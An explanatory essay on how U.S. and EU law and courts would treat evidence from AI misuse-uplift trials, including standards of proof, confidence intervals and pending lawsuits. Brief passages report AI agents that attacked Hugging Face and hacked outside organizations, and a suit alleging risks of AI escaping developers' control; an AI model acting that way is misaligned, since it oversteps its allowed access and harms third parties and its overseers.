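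The Act does not define "expert-level". The phrase describes how good the help is, whereas uplift is the difference the help makes. A model could give expert-level advice to someone who already has an expert colleague and add little, or it could greatly improve a novice's chances without giving expert-level advice. In a dispute, one side could cite a trial in which novices with models outscored unaided experts on a written virology test, and the other could cite Active Site's trial, in which few novices with models finished the core laboratory tasks.

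A second clause excludes from the definition information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. An internet-only control group fits this baseline of public information well. But the exclusion covers only information, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to a model that helps someone work out why an experiment failed.

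SB 53's definition is narrower for hacking. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that a person directs with a model's help seems to fall outside it. The definition may therefore not cover the kind of uplift that RAND's cyber trial measured.

California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The Act does not ban the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no standard of proof for those suits, so the state's default, preponderance of the evidence, should apply.

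The most likely dispute about a trial would concern the ban on any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". Suppose a company cited Active Site's main result and wrote that a randomized trial had shown its models give no uplift. The Attorney General could argue that the sentence was misleading because the data were compatible with a 2.6-fold increase in success. She or he would not have to prove that the models gave any uplift at all. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances", and the company would probably have to prove that the exemption applied. Publishing the interval beside the claim would make that much easier. (Investors can bring similar complaints under securities law, which has its own test of what is material.)

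The penalty for breaking one's own framework may matter more, because the company writes the framework and so chooses the threshold and, in effect, who loses when a trial is inconclusive. An imprecise null result triggers nothing if the framework requires extra safeguards only once the company "determines" that a model gives significant uplift, but it does trigger them if the framework requires them whenever the company cannot rule out such uplift. Anthropic applied the second kind of rule to Claude Opus 4. A company that worries about penalties has some reason to prefer the first kind, or to use words so vague that nobody could prove a breach.

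Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The accusation could have become the first test of the law, but the Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI lists other statutes in its caption.

SB 53 is more explicit about proof in its protections for whistleblowers. An employee who works on safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals one. That standard is low, and an unpublished trial with a worrying upper limit might meet it. If the company retaliates, the employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it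 would have acted the same way without the report, but neither side has to prove that the model was dangerous.

If a case did depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have to show that, more likely than not, a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe existed. The catastrophe itself would not have to be more likely than not. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 50 deaths might well be material.

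### New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

New York came closer to requiring proof about the model itself. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act originally barred large developers from releasing a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as JD Supra quotes it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a stricter test than California's "foreseeable" risk. A state lawyer relying on that ban would have needed evidence of what people could do with the model, and uplift trials would have been an obvious source.

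The final version dropped the ban. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk". Disputes will therefore probably concern what a company published and whether it kept to it, much as in California. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can be penalized under it as of December 2026.

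The same alert describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, a difference from California that could become important for trials. Davis Polk adds that this office will enforce some provisions and the state Attorney General others. The office might require assessments to report intervals and statistical power, though the Act does not oblige it to do so.

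Congress could override both states. SB 53 gives way to the extent that federal law preempts, or displaces, it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Swenson (2026) wrote in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had "stopped short of regulating the technology". In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order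 cannot repeal a state statute.

### Suits over harm that has already happened

If someone used a model in an attack, an injured person could sue the developer for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or for selling a defective product. The plaintiff would have to prove each part of the claim, including that the model helped cause the harm, by a preponderance of the evidence.

Uplift would matter to causation. The plaintiff would argue that the attacker needed the model, and the developer would reply that a search engine would have been enough. An uplift trial on volunteers could inform that argument, but the attacker's chat logs would usually be better evidence of what this person asked for and what help they received. The developer might also argue that a crime by a stranger was unforeseeable, but that would be harder to defend if the company had published tests of how well its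 models help people build weapons.

In California, once a plaintiff has proved that a product's design caused the injury, they can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). Inconclusive evidence about those benefits and risks then counts against the manufacturer. However, lawyers disagree about whether an AI model is a "product".

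The closest existing case is the Florida Attorney General's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports claims of negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters. If the case reaches trial, the court may have to decide how much the chatbot's help contributed to a crime, though one involving a much more familiar weapon than those in the biology trials.

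Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, require stronger evidence. California's Civil Code demands clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". This higher standard applies to the company's conduct and state of mind, while the plaintiff can still prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence. An uplift trial could matter here even if it never showed uplift, because it is a record of what the company knew. An upper confidence limit alone is poor evidence of malice, but an executive who read that a tripling of novices' success was still possible, and then told the public that the trial had found no danger, would be in a worse position than one who had never commissioned a trial.

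### Injunctions and the November 2026 suit

Plaintiffs can seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before an attack happens, so they may have to rely on predictions. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on that date, and from letting AI systems direct research into more capable AI.

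The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. The one most likely to raise the issue of misuse uplift is deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. The others concern self-improving AI, superintelligence, hacking by AI systems and escape from developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

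The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings as evidence of danger. It alleges that the companies describe their technology as a catastrophic risk, "including by enabling AI-driven cyberattacks and bioweapons", and adds that they "are not wrong". It cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about large-scale biological attacks.

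This is a sensible strategy, because courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, and using them avoids having to explain confidence intervals. But many of the quoted warnings are forecasts, which show what executives feared but don't measure how much a model now on sale adds to a person's ability. Anthropic's June statement that Claude Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers is more specific, but it describes the model without its safeguards. It would also be much weaker evidence against the other four developers, who did not make the statement.

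The order the plaintiffs seek would cover models more capable than any that existed on November 12, and no uplift trial can test a model that doesn't exist. The court would have to extrapolate from older models, which helps the plaintiffs only if the court accepts that capabilities keep rising. Otherwise, they would have little direct evidence.

The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have "lost money or property" because of the practice they complain about, so a general fear of catastrophe does not qualify. To win a permanent injunction, they would then have to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence and show that it is likely to continue or recur.

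Plaintiffs can also seek a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and strength on one can partly make up for weakness on the other. The extreme harm alleged here would help the plaintiffs, but they would still need some reasonable prospect of winning. Federal courts are stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A plaintiff whose best evidence was that a trial had failed to exclude a large uplift would struggle to meet that test.

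Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the nonprofits' case as of November 13. Three days later, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in the same court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the case involves loss of control rather than misuse by a person. It alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". The caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law.

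Unlike the nonprofits, the state does not have to show that it lost money or property. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a statute provides for injunctions and a public body shows that it will probably win, California courts also presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, who then has to rebut that presumption. The Attorney General could therefore win a temporary order in a case where Public Citizen would fail with the same evidence about a model.

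A request for an injunction can have effects before a judge rules on it. In September, Florida asked its court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November but that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and said it would not resume until it added safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

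The European Union puts more of the work on developers. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health and safety. Because the risks need only be "possible", a developer can't wait for a statistically significant result before acting.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under these rules. A developer can try to avoid the rules by offering "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but the European Commission can reject those arguments. This is one of the few settings in which a company has to establish something close to the absence of uplift, and an imprecise null result does little to establish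 that.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That is close to misuse uplift, but the chapter, like company policies, leaves "significantly" undefined. It lists human uplift studies among the methods a developer may use. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and allow for uncertainty in their estimates, so a wide interval should count against release.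 The developer makes that judgment first, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge it. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk when an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". This standard is lower than proof that the model gives uplift, and it fits the precautionary approach of much EU law. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about a different danger, after the companies' agents hacked outside organizations. It also reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

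### When a court reviews an agency's finding

A court that reviews an agency's decision about uplift examines the agency's evidence and reasoning rather than deciding the question afresh. If a U.S. federal agency has held a formal hearing, the court usually asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. The Supreme Court defines substantial evidence as "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". For most other federal decisions, the court asks whether the agency was arbitrary or capricious. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must consider the relevant data and explain how it got from the facts to its choice. New York's courts use similar tests for state agencies, and those tests would apply to the new RAISE Act office.

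Both tests leave agencies a lot of room. One agency could stress the small absolute effect in the Active Site trial and do nothing, while another could stress that the relative effect might still be large and demand safeguards. A court might uphold both decisions if each agency had openly addressed the evidence against its own. An agency that declared "no uplift" and ignored the interval would be much easier to challenge. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, which describes uplift fairly well.

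Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have interpreted statutes for themselves, with less deference to agencies. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm". If Congress passed the bill, a judge would decide what that phrase means but would probably defer to the department on whether a particular model was capable of such harm.

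The table compares the rules in these settings.

| Setting | What the party must show | Who has the burden | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalties (in force) | Misleading statement, breach of the company's own framework, or failure to publish or report | California Attorney General | Preponderance |
| SB 53 retaliation (in force) | Report contributed to retaliation; then, company would have acted anyway | Employee; then company | Preponderance; then clear and convincing |
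| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Similar failures to publish, report or comply | State office or Attorney General | Probably preponderance |
| Negligence or product liability | Fault or defect, causation and harm | Plaintiff, though a California manufacturer may have to justify its design | Preponderance |
| Punitive damages in California | Oppression, fraud or malice | Plaintiff | Clear and convincing |
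| Preliminary injunction | Prospect of winning, and harm in the meantime | Plaintiff, with a presumption that can help public bodies in California | Sliding scale in California; irreparable harm "likely" in federal court |
| Permanent injunction | Violation likely to continue or recur | Plaintiff | Preponderance |
| Exemption from EU systemic-risk duties | Model does not present systemic risks | Developer | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" |
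| EU request to reduce a risk | Concern arising from an official evaluation | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" |
| Review of a U.S. agency | Agency lacked adequate evidence or reasons | Challenger | Substantial evidence, or arbitrary and capricious |

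## How do the civil standards of proof map onto a confidence interval?

A civil standard of proof sets how probable a claim must be, but a confidence interval does not give the probability that a claim is true, so one cannot be converted directly into the other. A judge can apply the standard to an interval only by adding a prior, choosing the smallest uplift that matters and deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be. Depending on those choices, the same trial result can favor either side.

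Neither a 95% confidence level nor a p-value of 0.05 means that uplift has been proved to a 95% probability, because neither figure includes how plausible uplift was before the trial.

*Apples and Oranges* (Kaye, 1987) found such misreadings in law review articles, textbooks and judicial opinions, and they persist. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), an article in a journal for judges, says in a footnote that significance tests give "the probability that a result is a function of chance".

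### Neil Cohen's theory and Kaye's reply

Kaye was answering Neil Cohen, a law professor who had tried to build confidence intervals into the standards of proof. Cohen's 1985 article, *Confidence in Probability*, starts from the observation that six heads in ten tosses and 600,000 heads in a million both suggest a 60% chance of heads, but only the second is good evidence for it. Under the usual theory, a plaintiff wins if the claim is more than 50% probable. As Kaye describes it, Cohen's theory also requires the whole confidence interval around that probability to lie above 50%.

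In Cohen's main example, a supplier sends a customer a computer chip, which gets lost in the post. The customer has to pay if the chip worked. The supplier had picked it at random from a batch, and 51 of the 100 chips it tested from that batch worked. The best estimate is a 51% chance that the lost chip worked, but the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 42.8%, so Cohen concludes that the supplier loses.

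Cohen accepted that 95% might be too demanding for a civil case. He preferred the confidence level at which false positives and false negatives are equally likely. Kaye and Stern still reject this proposal in their guide for judges. Kaye tests the proposal on a simpler version of the case, in which one of two machines made the batch. Half of the poorer machine's chips work, compared with 60% of the better machine's. The poorer machine makes twice as many batches. The court has to decide from a sample of 100 chips whether the better machine made this batch.

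| Rule for finding that the better machine made the batch | Working chips needed | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% significance level | 58 | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| Equal error rates | 56 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| More probable than not | 57 | 8% | 27% | 14% |

Choosing the more probable machine produces the fewest mistakes overall because it is the only rule that takes account of how common each machine's batches are. The differences are small here, but under the equal-error rule a judge who saw 56 working chips would name the better machine, although the probability that it made the batch is only about 43%. If the better machine made only one batch in ten, the equal-error rule would still be wrong 16% of the time, while a judge who ignored the sample and always named the poorer machine would be wrong 10% of the time. In the same way, if few AI models give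 uplift, a court that balanced the two error rates could be wrong more often than one that never found uplift.

Kaye accepts that people are reluctant to decide a case on thin evidence, but he thinks a confidence interval is the wrong way to express that reluctance. His example is a psychologist's estimate that at least 77% of the criminal suspects whom a polygraph marked as deceptive really were deceptive. A statistician put the margin of error at about ten points either way. The true figure could as easily be 87% as 67%, so Kaye sees no reason for the uncertainty to count against one side. He would rather ask whether someone should have collected more evidence, and count the missing evidence against a party that could easily have collected it. In an uplift case that party would often be the developer, since it has the model and can usually afford a larger trial.

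### The costs of error set the threshold

Kaye's position rests on a decision rule that weighs the loss from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a model gives uplift above the margin, C1 the loss from finding uplift when there is none, and C2 the loss from missing real uplift.

- If the court finds uplift, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1.
- If it finds no uplift, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C2.

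Finding uplift is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a false finding and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If a false finding is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false finding, the threshold falls to 10%, and this kind of imbalance is one justification for precautionary rules.

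According to Kaye, Neil Cohen confused how serious an error is with how often it happens. Setting the two error rates equal does not make the two errors equally serious.

Some critics of the rule accept its mathematics. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the threshold that best serves social welfare depends on things the traditional standards mostly ignore. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages some useful ones. In an uplift case, the court would have to decide who should win and also estimate how each possible threshold would change what developers build and release, which few judges would have the evidence to do.

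### What percentages do judges have in mind?

Preponderance of the evidence corresponds to an obvious probability, but clear and convincing evidence does not. The best-known attempt to find one is *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a sentencing decision by Judge Jack Weinstein of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York. Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case, and the government wanted a longer sentence, alleging that he belonged to the Gambino crime family. Weinstein asked ten judges of his court what percentage they attached to each standard.

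All ten judges put preponderance at 51% or just above 50%. Eight gave a figure for clear and convincing evidence, ranging from 60% to 75%. Of the other two, one called the standard "elusive and unhelpful" and one could not put a number on it. Estimates for proof beyond a reasonable doubt ran from 76% to 95%, so one judge would have convicted at 76%, only one point above what another required in civil cases that use the clear and convincing standard.

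Weinstein himself put clear and convincing evidence at above 70%. He held Fatico's case to a slightly stricter standard, "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which he put at above 80%. He took an 80% threshold to mean preferring four mistakes against the government to one against the defendant, the four-to-one ratio in the formula above. He found that the probability of membership was at least 80% and gave Fatico a longer sentence. By the same formula, the judges' range of 60% to 75% implies that a false finding is one and a half to three times as bad as a miss.

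A larger survey gave similar results. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports answers collected between 2007 and 2012 from 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. On average, they put clear and convincing evidence at 73% and preponderance at 54%. Their answers for "substantial probability" averaged 55% but varied much more widely. Courts in Washington, D.C., treat that phrase as equivalent to the likelihood of success needed for an injunction.

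Jurors may require stronger proof than the law does. In a 1971 study that the article describes, 69 jurors in Illinois put preponderance of the evidence at 7.3 out of 10, while judges put it at 6.1. If that is still typical, a plaintiff who showed a 60% chance of uplift would meet the legal standard but might still lose.

### Probabilities from the Active Site trial

The threshold is 50% for preponderance of the evidence and roughly 75% for clear and convincing evidence. A court needs a probability to compare with these thresholds, and the Active Site trial can provide several. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

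That interval gives a rough probability that the true risk ratio exceeds any margin m, if we assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. Their midpoint is 0.331, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.39. They are 1.264 apart, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.264 / 3.92, or about 0.32. The probability that the true ratio exceeds m is the share of this bell curve above the logarithm of m.

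For any uplift, m is 1, which lies 1.03 standard deviations below the midpoint, so the probability is about 85%. The probability is 41% for at least a 1.5-fold increase and 13% for at least a doubling. Hong and colleagues' full model gives 85.5% for any uplift, which is close to the approximation.

The trial's primary endpoint, completion of all three core tasks, supports a different conclusion. There were nine successes, and the risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Under a flat prior, which treats every value of the logarithm of the risk ratio as equally likely beforehand, the chance of any uplift is only 35%.

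The table also applies two other priors to the same nine successes. The skeptical prior is centered on no difference, with a 95% chance that the model at most halves or doubles the success rate. The forecast prior uses predictions for the trial from specialists and experienced forecasters, who expected 27% success with models and 12% without. It is centered on the ratio of those rates, 2.25, and its 95% range is set at 1 to 5.

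| Result used | Prior | Any uplift | At least 1.5-fold | At least twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task, pooled data | Hong and colleagues' | 85% | 41% | 13% |
| Core sequence, pooled data | Hong and colleagues' | 78% | 30% | 7% |
| Core sequence, completions only | Flat | 35% | 15% | 6% |
| Core sequence, completions only | Skeptical | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Core sequence, completions only | Forecast | 92% | 59% | 27% |
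| Cell culture | Flat | 96% | 9% | Under 1% |

Whether a plaintiff meets a civil standard of proof depends on both the endpoint and the amount of uplift the law requires. A plaintiff who relied on the typical-task estimate would prove some uplift by clear and convincing evidence, while one who relied on the primary endpoint and a flat prior would not even reach a preponderance. If the law required a 1.5-fold increase, the typical-task estimate would meet neither standard.

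The prior has the largest effect where the data are weakest. With nine successes, the chance of uplift could be 35% or 92%, depending on what the court believed before seeing the trial data. The 92% comes mostly from the forecasts, which implied about a 97% chance that models would help, and the trial data lowered that only slightly. Those forecasts greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, which is a reason to discount them.

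No prior in the table is neutral. The flat prior gives a tenfold to hundredfold increase the same weight as an increase of up to tenfold, which nobody believes about a chatbot. A different flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely instead of every logarithm, raises the 35% to about 37%. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as "weakly informative", but they have published the analysis code, so an opposing expert could rerun it with different priors.

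### A shortcut for reading an interval

With a flat prior, a reader can compare a confidence interval with the standards of proof without further calculation, as long as they measure distances on a logarithmic scale.

- Preponderance requires the middle of the interval to be above the margin.
- Clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75%, requires the same of a point about a third of the way from the middle to the lower end.
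- Statistical significance, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, requires the lower end itself to be above 1. This corresponds to a probability of 97.5%.

Considering only chance error, the civil standards are much easier to meet than statistical significance. The cell culture result among everyone randomized had an interval from 0.97 to 1.62. Its middle is 1.25, and the point a third of the way from there to the lower end is about 1.15. Both are above 1, so the result passes both civil standards for any uplift, although it was not statistically significant.

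The shortcut also explains why the argument in *Giles v. Wyeth* that a p-value of 0.15 means 85% certainty can seem to work. Subtracting a one-sided p-value from 1 gives roughly the right probability, but only with a flat prior. Someone who began with even odds that the models made no difference at all to cell culture could end up at most 82% sure that they made a difference, not 96%. This is because even the explanation that fits the data best fits them only 4.5 times as well as no difference does.

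All of these figures cover only chance error, not bias in the trial, differences between safe and harmful tasks, or the release of newer models since the trial. A court that accepted the 85% for a typical task, but was only 70% sure that the help would carry over to harmful work, would be about 60% sure of both.

### Proof as a comparison of two stories

Multiplying probabilities like this leads to a well-known puzzle. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that a developer was careless, that its model gave uplift and that the uplift caused an injury. If these elements are independent and each is 60% probable, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. Yet courts ask whether the plaintiff has proved each element, and 60% is enough to prove each one.

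Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, resolves the puzzle by dropping the 50% threshold. In his view, jurors compare the plaintiff's story with the defendant's and choose the more probable one. The plaintiff's full story has a 22% chance of being true, but every specific alternative is less likely. For example, there is about a 14% chance that the developer was careless and the model gave uplift, but something else caused the injury. The defendant cannot add the alternatives together and argue only that the plaintiff's story is false.

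To compare the stories, Cheng uses Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the plaintiff's story is true, divided by its probability if the defendant's story is true. Cheng argues that a civil court should treat the parties as equals at the start, which makes the prior odds 1. The plaintiff then wins if the likelihood ratio is above 1.

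On that test, the Active Site data again support one claim but not another. A plaintiff who claimed a 25% improvement in cell culture would win, because the results fit that improvement about 4.5 times as well as they fit no difference. But a claim that novices' success doubled would fail, since the primary endpoint fits no difference about 2.5 times as well as it fits a doubling.

But a plaintiff who sees the results first can claim exactly the effect that the trial observed, which fits the data better than any other. In the invented trial from the first section, with 15 successes against 10, a true rise from 10% to 15% fits the data 1.8 times as well as no difference does. Any trial in which the model group did better would pass Cheng's test, however small. Kaye had warned in 1987 that evidence can be more probable under one hypothesis while the other is still more likely to be true. Cheng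 accepts that his test ignores how common each situation is. He presents it as a description of what courts do, and doubts that it is the best way to find the truth.

Cheng also accepts that 50% is the right threshold when a dispute is about one question with only two possible answers, such as whether a driver was speeding. Whether a model at least doubles novices' success is such a question, so the 50% threshold works when uplift is the only issue in dispute. Cheng's account matters more when uplift is one of several things the plaintiff must prove.

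### The objection to verdicts on bare statistics

Some lawyers would object to any verdict that rested on a probability from a trial. Their standard example comes from *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organizers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. There is a 50.1% chance he did not pay, so on a simple reading of the preponderance standard he should lose, and so should every other spectator, including the 499 who paid. Most people find that unacceptable. In a similar puzzle, a bus forces a driver off the road, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80% of the blue buses in town.

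According to Cheng, American courts have generally refused to award damages on such evidence alone. Kaye calls the idea that the law clearly forbids it "largely a myth". He thinks plaintiffs lose these cases, if they do, because they could easily have found better evidence and didn't. Cheng says they lose because the number of unpaid seats would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which means the evidence favors neither side.

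An uplift trial is different because its results depend on whether the model helps people. Cheng makes the same point about epidemiology, which courts accept and sometimes require as proof that a chemical can cause a disease. A well-run study is more likely to find extra cases if the chemical is harmful than if it is harmless. The objection to bare statistics is therefore weak when the issue is whether a model gives uplift in general. It is much stronger when a plaintiff uses the average result for volunteers to prove that a model helped one particular attacker, especially if the attacker's chat logs are available.

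### The rule that relative risk must exceed 2

As a rule of thumb, courts in injury cases treat an exposure as the probable cause of a particular person's injury if it more than doubles the risk across a population. The rule comes mainly from lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that some families blamed for birth defects. In 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to it, the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiffs needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court also tied the preponderance standard to a doubling of risk in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), though it added that a relative risk above 2 was not a litmus test.

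Relative risk is another name for the risk ratio, or RR. Suppose 10 in 1,000 children have a defect without the drug and 15 in 1,000 have it with the drug. The relative risk is 1.5. Of the 15 affected children who were exposed, 10 would have had the defect anyway, so the drug caused 5 cases in 15, or a third. In general, the share of exposed cases that the exposure caused is

(RR − 1) / RR.

The share of defects among exposed children that is attributable to the drug is 33% at a relative risk of 1.5, 50% at 2 and 67% at 3. If nothing else distinguishes one exposed child from another, the drug more likely than not caused a given child's defect only when the relative risk is above 2.

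The same arithmetic could apply to a person who carried out an attack with a model's help. If the true risk ratio for the attack were 1.42, the chance that this person would have failed without the model would be about 30%, and an injured plaintiff with no other evidence would lose. But the formula assumes that the model never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. If its bad advice does make some people fail, the model caused a larger share of the successes than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out evidence about the individual. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to treat a risk ratio of 2 as a strict cut-off in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an asbestos case, partly because evidence about a particular patient can make up for a lower ratio.

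The rule has no bearing on whether a model gives uplift. A risk ratio of 1.2 is uplift, and across many users it could mean many more people able to cause harm, even though most of those who succeeded would have done so without the model. A regulator may still choose 2 as its margin, but that would be a judgment about how much extra risk to tolerate. In a suit to prevent an attack, no injury has happened yet, so there is no cause to trace.

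The size of a relative risk does not show how strong the evidence is. A trial with a relative risk of 1.2 and an interval from 1.1 to 1.3 would be excellent evidence of uplift, but it would fail the rule that the relative risk must exceed 2. The ten-person Los Alamos pilot had a relative risk of 3 on the first attempt, which passes the rule, but its interval ran from about 0.45 to 20.

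## When do courts require statistically significant evidence?

The Los Alamos pilot's risk ratio of 3 has a confidence interval that includes 1, so it is not statistically significant. An American court might still let a jury hear about it. No general rule requires significance, and the appeals courts disagree about how much to insist on it. They have been strictest when large studies had already failed to find an effect, and most lenient when the harm was so rare that no practical study could have reached significance.

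### "Two or three standard deviations"

The best-known numerical guide comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Rodrigo Partida, convicted of burglary in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had kept Mexican-Americans like him off its grand juries. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years, or 39%.

In a footnote to the majority opinion, Justice Blackmun calculated that random selection from the population would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of

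√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. Blackmun wrote that for samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the gap exceeded "two or three" standard deviations. The Court also relied on the highly subjective way officials picked grand jurors. It held that the figures and the method together required the state to explain the gap, and the state offered almost no evidence. Justice Powell, one of four dissenters, accepted that chance had not produced the gap. He did not think this proved deliberate discrimination, because three of the five commissioners who chose the grand jurors were Mexican-American.

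The Court repeated the phrase three months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Over two years, the district, near St. Louis, hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black. Black teachers made up 5.7% of teachers in the surrounding county, but 15.4% if the city of St. Louis was included. The shortfall was less than two standard deviations when measured against the county alone, and more than six when the city was included. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right. An uplift trial can raise the same difficulty, because its baseline depends on whether the control group is allowed to use search engines with built-in AI.

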